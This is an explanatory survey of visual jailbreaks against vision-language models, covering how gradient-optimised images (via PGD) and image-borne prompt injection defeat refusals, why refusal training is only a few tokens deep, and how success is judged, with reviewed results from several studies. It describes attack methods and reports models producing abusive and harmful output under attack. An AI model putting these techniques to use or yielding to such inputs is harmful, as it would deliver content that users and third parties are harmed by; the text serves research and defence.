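# Visual jailbreaks of vision-language models and how they differ from adversarial examples against classifiers

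## How vision-language models read images, and what an adversarial example is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces free text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in it, or a scanned page and ask for a transcript. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests. A visual jailbreak is an image that leads a VLM to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreak images are optimised, meaning that a program computed their pixels by following gradients, and a person cannot tell their effect by looking at them. Others are readable, meaning that their words, objects or layout convey the request in a form a person could work out.

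Optimised images come from an older finding about image classifiers, the networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers attack VLMs with almost the same algorithm that was used against classifiers. Much of the rest of the classifier literature, including its defences, applies poorly to VLMs because of how a VLM handles an image and what the original finding was.

### From pixels to an answer

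LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a convenient example of how these models read images, because its design is simple and several early attack papers used it. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from two existing networks: the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and Vicuna, an open chat model.

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The vision encoder cuts the grid into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists the parts of one such model, LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so each image yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

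The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works on word embeddings. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. LLaVA therefore needs a projector, a small trained network that maps the encoder's vectors into the space of the word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W that computed H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and each vector in H has as many dimensions as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead.

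After projection, the image is a series of vectors in the same sequence as the user's question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, describes the patch vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The difference that matters to an attacker is that a word embedding has to come from a table with a fixed number of rows, whereas an image vector can land at points in the space that no word occupies.

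The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far; the software picks a token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The image vectors stay in the context while the model writes its answer, so every token of the answer depends on them. Each operation between the pixels and the probabilities has a computable slope, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate how the probability of a given sentence would change if one pixel became slightly brighter.

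Newer models keep the same three parts with refinements. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector, called a merger, that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one. Extra mergers feed vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 learned from text, images and video mixed together from the start, but it still has a vision encoder, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 12B drops the encoder and projects raw image patches straight into the embedding space, but the image still arrives as continuous vectors.

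Other models convert the picture into tokens from a vocabulary shared with text. Meta's Chameleon, the usual research example, turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries inside a total vocabulary of 65,536, according to *MoMa* (2024). Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a Swiss open model with 131,072 image codes, and *LongCat-Next* (2026) puts text, vision and audio into one discrete space. These models are harder to attack with gradients because converting a patch to a code means rounding it to a codebook entry. A tiny change in the pixels either leaves the code as it was or swaps it for another, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

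### Where refusals come from

A language model trained only to continue internet text follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse and profanity in its data. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes the model towards the kind of output that human annotators preferred. If the examples include harmful requests and the preferred response is to decline, the model learns to decline such requests.

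This training makes the tokens that begin a refusal likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that begin a helpful answer unlikely. It does not rule out the harmful answer completely, so an input that shifts these probabilities back can make the model produce it.

In early open VLMs, the refusals came from a language model that had learned to refuse from text alone. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) attacked MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which were built by adding vision to Vicuna while keeping its weights frozen. Without an image, both models are identical to the text-only Vicuna, so they refuse the same requests. Vicuna had learned to refuse from conversations collected from ChatGPT. The third model in the study was a LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained with instruction tuning and RLHF, again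 on text.

The original LLaVA recipe did update the language model on image data, but that data was not designed to teach refusals. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples. These were 58,000 conversations about pictures, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions, with no category for requests to decline. Harmful requests accompanied by pictures were therefore unfamiliar to the model, but it takes measurements inside the models to tell whether that is why images weaken refusals. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the encoder, merger and language model jointly on about two trillion tokens after a short first stage, so results on MiniGPT-4 may not apply to models of that kind.

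### Adversarial examples against classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a good image classifier can give different labels to two pictures that look the same. Most people who worked on image recognition at the time assumed it would not. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, the researchers found a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Their best-known figure shows photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled correctly before they were altered and labelled as ostriches afterwards.

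Random noise has no comparable effect. The same researchers added noise to images of handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Computed changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The definition most papers now use fixes a limit on the change. Write x for the image, f(x) for the label the classifier gives it, and δ for the change, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

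|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as the ostrich, replaces the second condition with f(x + δ) = that label. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Papers often write it as a fraction of 255 because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value change by up to 16. The limit is a convenient but rough substitute for "a person would not notice".

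How can so small a change do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that fits in a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the classifier behaves linearly near the image, and its score for the correct label leads the runner-up by 0.5. The gradient of that lead is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the lead changes as that value changes. Suppose the absolute values of the slopes sum to 60, and the budget is ε = 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps. The attacker moves every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the lead. The total fall is

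0.01 × 60 = 0.6,

so the lead goes from 0.5 to −0.1 and the label flips. Any budget above 0.5/60, or about 0.0083, would have been enough.

Each pixel has only a tiny effect here. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so the average slope in the example is about 0.0004, and changing one value shifts the lead by about four millionths. The shifts add up because they are all in the same direction. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the shifts would mostly cancel. With slopes of equal size, the lead would typically change by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than 0.6, which is why random noise is harmless. Larger inputs are easier to attack because the total effect grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

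Goodfellow and colleagues used the argument to build an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear and takes one step of size ε. On handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. This success is decent evidence for the linear account, but there are other explanations. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) discusses the linear account alongside an earlier idea, that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space, and a later one, that classifiers rely on features that predict the label well in the data but break under small changes. Theoretical work on the question continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

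Real networks are only roughly linear, and their slopes change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard method. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If any value is now more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit, a step called projection. The process then repeats with a new gradient computed from the updated image.

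PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained classifiers on PGD's output as a defence. Against their strongest attacks, the best digit classifier kept an accuracy above 89%, but accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, was 46%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Attacking a VLM uses the same loop, except that the loss has to score text.

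### The vocabulary of attacks

PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called white-box, and one that uses only the model's outputs is called black-box. (Security writers sometimes prefer open-box and closed-box, as NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* does.) An attacker without the target model's weights can still optimise an image on a different model and then try it on the target. If the image works there too, the attack is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between classifiers from the beginning. When they tested one network on digits altered to fool another, its error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

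"Universal" means different things in the two fields. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) uses it for one small change that makes a classifier mislabel almost any photograph it is added to. In jailbreak research, it describes a single image that works with many different text requests.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful, and studies use very different judges. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for a chosen toxic word, and noticed a few cases where the model produced the word and then added that it was joking or that such language was inappropriate. Qi and colleagues read the answers themselves in their main test. Rando and colleagues used two judge models, one to decide whether an answer was unsafe and one to decide whether it was a refusal. Models also differ in how often they give harmful answers without an attack.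 With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 did so in 20% to 50% of attempts, depending on the category of request, whereas Chameleon did so for 2.5% of a different set of prompts. A success rate of 60% would therefore be a much larger effect on Chameleon than on MiniGPT-4.

Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who supplies both the image and the harmful request and wants the answer. In image-borne prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an image that an honest user's model later processes. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, where the attacker controls only a banner advertisement in the browser.

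A third party carrying out an injection attack has good reason to hide the perturbation, but a jailbreaking user has none and can submit an image of coloured static if it works. A perturbation budget therefore suits injection better than jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues set no limit on the pixels, while Qi and colleagues ran their attack both with and without budgets. In a jailbreak experiment, a budget such as 16/255 is a way to measure how little change is enough, since a real user would not have to stay within it.

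## What changes when the attacker aims at text instead of a label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when a wrong label from a fixed list scores higher than the correct one, which is easy to check. A VLM generates text instead, and with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size of Chameleon's, it has about 4.3 billion possible two-token answers. Many longer answers to a harmful request would suit the attacker equally well, so the attacker has to choose some text to aim for, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the answer was harmful.

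### A loss for text

The usual approach is to pick a target text and make it likely. If the target consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₘ, the loss is

loss = − Σ log p(tᵢ | image, prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Each term is close to zero when the model gives that token a high probability, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the sum of the terms equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole target. PGD changes the pixels to reduce this sum.

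Suppose an attacker's target is two tokens that would open a helpful answer. Before the attack, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.02, because it is much more likely to begin with a refusal, and gives the second a probability of 0.9 if the first is already in place. The loss is 3.91 + 0.11 = 4.02, and the probability of producing both tokens is 0.018. After the attack, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, so the loss falls to 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.56 and the probability of producing both rises to 0.57. The model now opens this way every time if the software always picks the most likely token, and in 57% of its answers if the software samples tokens according to their probabilities.

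Nearly all of the improvement came from the first token because the loss is logarithmic. Raising the first token's probability from 0.02 to 0.03 would lower the loss by 0.41, while raising the second's from 0.90 to 0.91 would lower it by only 0.01. The gradient therefore concentrates on the target token with the lowest probability.

The formula always conditions on the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have written something else, so one pass through the model scores all the target tokens at once. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an attacker who wanted to score the model's own answer would have to let it write that answer token by token and then trace the gradient back through every step.

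The target text does not have to answer a particular request. Qi and colleagues summed the same loss over 66 abusive sentences, with only the image as input. They borrowed the idea from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by training its input and leaving its weights unchanged. They reasoned that an image that made those sentences likely might make the model more harmful in general, and the image did also weaken refusals on subjects the sentences did not cover.

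### Why the opening words often suffice

The target can be much shorter than the answer the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues targeted only the first few words and found that a model that begins with harmful text continues to produce it. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of the full answers that start with it. An image that makes the opening likely therefore makes it likely that the model will give one of those answers, and the attacker doesn't have to write any of them out.

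Research on text-only models suggests why this works. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to come from teaching the model to start with a refusal. Even a model without safety training can finish the refusal, since text that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. This protection is also easy to bypass. When the researchers started the answers of safety-trained models with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions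 rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

The way developers train models would produce this pattern. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and they hardly ever write an answer that is harmful for a sentence and then declines. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* adds that training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing a few early tokens over changing many.

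These were all text-only models, but the early open VLMs took their refusals from such models, so one would expect them to have the same weakness. Qi, Panda and colleagues reduced it by training models on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. These models often resisted common attacks better. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current language models as concentrated in the first few tokens. It proposes having the model write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies.

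Making an agreeable opening likely does not guarantee a harmful answer, and in newer models it often fails to produce one. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) attacked four text models from the Llama and Gemma families with GCG, a method that swaps tokens at the end of a request until the model is likely to begin with an agreeable phrase. They labelled 800 answers by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Attacks that reached a low loss met fewer outright refusals, but more of the answers stopped after the opening or went off topic. One answer to a request about planting a bomb gave advice about planting seeds. The failure rate stayed high even when the researchers inserted the agreeable opening into the answer themselves.

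Part of the problem was the choice of opening words. Llama-3, for example, rarely begins an answer with the stock phrase that most attacks aim for. When Zhu and colleagues chose openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from about 15% to at least 70%. Optimizing for opening words can therefore work on newer models too, but a low loss is weak evidence that the attack has succeeded.

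If the loss is badly chosen, an attack can reach a low loss and still fail. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attack on LLaMA-2 whose objective was to make a list of standard refusals unlikely. The model began refusing in mock Shakespeare instead: "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". The loss was low because none of the listed refusals was probable any more. An attack on a classifier cannot fail in the same way, because its loss measures the label itself.

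### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can check a classifier attack by comparing two labels. A jailbreak study needs a judge to decide whether the output is harmful, because no single string is the correct harmful answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list this in *Position*, a position paper on attacks against language models, among the reasons the field is harder to evaluate than the older work on classifiers.

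The judge that needs the least compute is a word list. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, is not an error message and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The low compute mattered because there were about 215,000 answers to sort. The rule makes predictable mistakes. It counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. It can count a refusal in unusual words, such as Shakespearean ones, as a jailbreak, and it can do the same with a harmless answer that misses the point.

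Most recent studies use a language model as the judge, but estimates of how well this works vary widely. For *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them jailbreaks. The experts agreed with each other 95% of the time, and GPT-4, the best automatic judge in the comparison, reached 88%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four text models. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 of these harmful, about 22%. Four other automatic judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same answers.

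Much of the gap between 88% and a coin flip comes from which answers were tested. The second study left out every answer that the first judge had passed as safe, and most of those would have been plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Its result applies to doubtful cases and does not mean that model judges are useless in general, but attack success rates depend heavily on those cases. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in their 800 answers. About 10% of attacks on Gemma-2 had really worked, but estimates from common judges ran as high as nearly 40%.

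Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100. An attacker who tries 100 times and counts any flagged answer as a success will report one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even if the model never produces anything harmful. The clearest case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

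Using a panel of judges helps only somewhat, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request in that study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Human labels also follow different standards in different studies. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, while Zhu and colleagues counted unrealistic answers as failed jailbreaks.

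An attack that uses images can also fail because the model misreads the picture. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) used three model judges, which all agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were over whether the model had complied or misunderstood the task, 31.1% were over whether it had refused or misunderstood, and only 3.8% were over whether it had refused or complied. Counting misreadings as failed attacks would make a model that often misreads images look safer than it is. *MMJailBench* (2026) deals with this by reporting a second success rate that leaves out the attempts in which the model misread the instruction. If 100 attempts yield 30 harmful answers and 40 misreadings, the ordinary success rate is 30%, but the rate among the attempts the model understood is 30/60, or 50%.

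### Whether the change has to be small

In attacks on classifiers, the limit ε on the change to each pixel helps hide the attack. It also keeps the correct label the same, so any other label is a mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, since the label ought to change. In a jailbreak, instructions for a violent crime are the wrong output whatever the picture shows, so the attacker doesn't need to stay close to an original image.

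A classifier is robust around a photograph if no change within the budget alters the label it assigns. To resist every visual jailbreak, a VLM must withhold the harmful answer whatever image it is given. Some classifier defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but the proof covers only a small region around each photograph, and a malicious user can choose an image outside it. Qi and colleagues concluded that the small bounds behind such defences "no longer apply" to jailbreaks, and noted that most of these defences also assume a fixed set of classes, which free text lacks.

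Experiments with small perturbation budgets can still show that a model is vulnerable. An attack that works at 16/255 also works for a user with no limit, who can submit the same image. But a defence that stops every attack at 16/255 may still fail against that user.

Guarantees that cover only small changes to an image are more useful against image-borne prompt injection, but they have gaps there too. NVIDIA observes that invisibility may not matter when a fully autonomous system processes the image, since no person is looking. An attacker who controls one banner on a web page can also change its pixels as much as they like, and a guarantee about tiny changes to every pixel does not cover large changes to a few.

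### Searching through images and searching through words

Images also give the attacker more room. Qi and colleagues put numbers on this for MiniGPT-4, in which a picture of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions. Each of the picture's 150,528 colour values has 256 settings, so the number of possible pictures is

256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷.

With a dictionary of 10,000 words, text in the same 32 positions allows 10,000³² = 10¹²⁸ combinations. Even with Chameleon's 65,536-entry dictionary, the figure would be only about 10¹⁵⁴.

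A VLM is vulnerable to visual jailbreaks if some of the images it accepts make a harmful answer likely and an attacker can find one of those images. The number of images a model accepts does not show this. A VLM that ignored its image input completely would accept just as many, but no image could jailbreak it. Similarly, the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues hardened with PGD accepts as many images as an unprotected one, but it resisted attack far better.

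Adversarial images are easier to find because pixel values can be treated as continuous. PGD can adjust every colour value at once, and because the adjustments are small, the loss changes roughly as the gradient predicts. Rounding the adjusted values to the whole numbers used in an image file usually weakens the attack only slightly, because the steps between those numbers are so small.

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount. The gradient can give a direction in which to move a word's embedding, but there may be no word nearby in that direction, and the gradient may not predict the effect of moving as far as the nearest one. The attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens and test the results. With 32 positions and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are about 320,000 possible single swaps at every step, and the best combination may require several swaps that don't help individually.

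Qi and colleagues gave a text attack the same loss and the same 32 positions as an image attack, and did not limit how strange the text could look. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than an image attack limited to pixel changes of 16/255. Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force on the small model GPT-2. The better of two leading methods solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. So a model that withstands a text attack may still be vulnerable to text that the search missed.

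This comparison is between search methods, which can improve. Qi and colleagues warned that no theorem guarantees the advantage of images and that better text search might narrow the gap. The jump Zhu and colleagues achieved on Llama-3 by changing the target openings suggests that poor objectives were also part of the problem. People can also write jailbreaks by hand, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that human jailbreakers still outperformed automated text attacks. Images are therefore the easier route for an attacker who relies on gradients, but they are not necessarily the most dangerous input.

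### A traffic light

In January 2026, NVIDIA published a demonstration that falls between a classifier attack and an attack on free text. PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM, received a photograph of a red traffic light with the fixed question "should I stop or go?" and answered "stop". The attacker had the model's weights, knew the question and could change only the image.

Since the answer was a single token, the loss could simply be the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". These scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and a difference of d between two logits means odds of eᵈ to one. After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, or odds of nearly 4 to 1. By step 8, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and at the end it led by 13.7 to 5.6, or odds of more than 3,000 to 1. This is very close to an attack on a classifier with two labels, and anyone can check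 if it worked, without a judge, by seeing whether the answer is "go". The model had nothing to refuse, so this was not a jailbreak. But "go" is a sensible reply to the question, so a program that received only the text would have no sign that anything was wrong.

When NVIDIA used the same procedure to aim for "eject", which was not one of the two options, the model answered "eject". The model was in effect a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, including many that the designer of a driving system would never have planned for. Software that expects "stop" or "go" needs a safe way to handle any other answer.

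NVIDIA also confined the changes to a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. This worked on the digital image, but the patch depended so much on exact placement, lighting and camera noise that the company thought a real sticker was unlikely to work. The demonstration used one scene and one model, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives no success rate. Other patches have been more robust, at least in simulation. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) optimised patches without using the models' gradients and tested them on three driving systems in the CARLA simulator. All three were severely vulnerable, with failures that lasted for many consecutive frames.

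## Experiments with full access: images optimised to defeat refusals

The attack on PaliGemma used a question about a traffic light, so there was no refusal to overcome. In mid-2023, two groups ran the same kind of attack on models that did refuse at least some requests. Qi and colleagues posted their results online first, followed shortly by Carlini and colleagues. Both groups had the models' weights and also tried text attacks, so image and text attacks can be compared.

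### One image and forty requests

Qi and colleagues mainly targeted the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. They made three images from a photograph of a panda, each with a different limit on how much any pixel could change, and a fourth from random noise with no limit. For each image, they ran PGD for 5,000 steps to raise the probability of the model generating 66 abusive sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general.

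To test the images, the researchers compiled 40 harmful instructions in four categories: identity attacks (abuse of a social group), disinformation, violence and crime, and malice toward humanity as a whole. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and read them. The table gives the percentage of answers they counted as harmful.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice toward humanity |
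|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Image, limit 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Image, limit 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Image, limit 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Text attack, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Every optimised image produced more harmful answers than the photograph in every category. The unlimited image produced the most for identity attacks and disinformation, while the 32/255 image produced the most in the other two categories.

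A looser limit sometimes made the attack worse, even though any picture within 32/255 of the panda is also within 64/255 of it. This is partly because PGD lowered the loss on the 66 sentences and did not use the 40 instructions. The samples were also small. The percentages fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions between the categories, in which case the last column would rest on only 30 answers per row, and the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% would be a difference of six answers. With the same split, the share of harmful answers across all 40 instructions would be about 40% for the photograph, 67% at 16/255, 78% at 32/255, 79% at 64/255 and 82% with no limit, rising as the limit loosens, as expected.

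MiniGPT-4 already complied with 40% of the harmful instructions when given the photograph, so its results are weak evidence that optimised images can defeat a safety system. A better test is the LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, whose language model had gone through RLHF. The main results for this model come from 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection chosen to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, a classifier of abusive text, scored the outputs. The share with at least one toxic attribute, such as a threat or profanity, rose from 9.2% without an attack to 52.3% with one, compared with a rise from 34.8% to 67.2% on MiniGPT-4. Weak initial refusals therefore can't account for the whole effect.

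Toxicity is a poor measure of harm, however. A model that continues a rude sentence in the same tone has not helped anyone commit a crime. Classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. Perspective API flagged 67.2% of MiniGPT-4's outputs, while Detoxify flagged 61.4%. Qi and colleagues presented their evaluation as a proof of concept and noted that reading answers by hand has no agreed standard either.

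The text attack in the last row of the table used about 12 times the computation of an image attack, but it produced harmful answers only 45.5% of the time across the 40 instructions (again assuming the split above), barely more than the unaltered photograph. On violence and crime, its rate was half the photograph's. But the text attack replaced the picture, so removing the picture may explain part of that drop. The text attack looked much stronger on the toxicity benchmark, where 54.8% of outputs were flagged, against 53.6% for the 16/255 image. It was weaker than the best images on both tests, but the size of the gap differed between them.

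### Why 66 sentences were enough

Qi and colleagues were surprised that the images elicited harmful output far beyond the scope of the 66 sentences. MiniGPT-4 generated abuse of groups the sentences did not cover, including Jews, Muslims and people with disabilities. It also produced misleading medical advice and guides to murder and arson, although the sentences were only insults.

The researchers explained this by comparing it to prompt tuning, where an input trained on some examples also helps a model with others. This might generalise because an input could make one insult likely by cueing its exact words, but can't easily do that for all 66. It may be easier to find an input that makes abuse likely in general. If the model learned during training that abuse and compliance with harmful requests tend to go together, the same input would make both more likely.

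The benchmark figures fit this account reasonably well, since the image had a strong effect on the kind of text it was optimised for and a weaker one on other kinds. With the unlimited image, the share of outputs that Perspective API marked as identity attacks rose more than sixfold, from 2.7% to 17.4%. Profanity rose from 25.1% to 43.3%, and sexually explicit text only from 12.2% to 14.6%.

A simpler explanation would also fit, in which the image just suppresses refusals and the model then does what the user asks. A comparison with an ordinary panda image can't distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison with an image optimised on inoffensive sentences might. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack closer to the simpler explanation. They optimised an image to make agreeable answers likely whatever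 the request was about, and combined it with an attack on the text. They reasoned that an image tied to one harmful subject, such as bombs, would not help with a question about drugs. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this worry was overdone, since images optimised on insults did help with requests about arson.

### Text attacks that failed, and a check on the attacks

Carlini and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether an attacker could make a model produce a chosen toxic text of one to three tokens. They first tried text attacks in a setting that resembles a real chat, where the attacker could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message but not the earlier conversation or the marker that opens the model's turn.

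The better of their two text methods, ARCA, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse, and 8% on Vicuna, which had learned to refuse. In these attacks, the attacker's tokens came after the question. When they came before it, the rate on LLaMA fell to 2%, so text attacks were poor at controlling an answer from even a short distance away. Taken alone, the 8% on Vicuna suggests that safety training worked.

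The image attacks succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA, on LLaMA Adapter (another open VLM) and on two versions of MiniGPT-4. The researchers started from random pixels, set no meaningful limit on the change, and ran PGD for at most 500 steps. PGD didn't have to move far from the starting image, and LLaVA needed the least change. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the average distances it lists (0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the rest) differ by a factor of about three to five. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both contained Vicuna, so the image attacks worked even with a language model that had resisted text attacks.

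The text attacks might have failed because Vicuna is robust to hostile text, or because they were too weak to find the text that would work. To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on GPT-2 problems they had already solved by brute force. For each problem, they took a fragment such as "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", placed up to a million token sequences in front of it, and recorded how GPT-2 continued the text. A few sequences produced something unusual. For instance, if the text before the name is "The first name [", the likely continuation is a closing bracket. The researchers chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million, then tested whether each attack method could find a sequence that produced them.

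Every problem was known to have a sequence that solved it, so a failure meant that the search had missed that sequence. ARCA was the better of the two methods, solving 11.1% of the problems. GBDA solved 3.1%, and 9.5% when given ten times as many tokens to work with.

The check showed that the 8% on Vicuna was no proof of robustness, but it did not prove that harmful text inputs for Vicuna exist, because the researchers ran it only on GPT-2. Brute force on the larger models would have taken too much computation. Their evidence about aligned models came from the images, which had shown that some input vectors make the language model produce toxic text. Those vectors need not match any words, so it was still possible that no text would have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured from both results that a better text attack might make an aligned text-only model produce harmful output.

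The 100% success rate for images is less alarming than it sounds, because it measures only whether the model produced a chosen toxic phrase, which a user could type without its help. The researchers also informally tested some harmful requests. When they asked an attacked model how to get away with murdering a neighbour, it replied that the first step was to identify where the neighbour's house was. The researchers called this "rather poor advice" and attributed it to the model's lack of competence.

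### Has the gap between images and text lasted?

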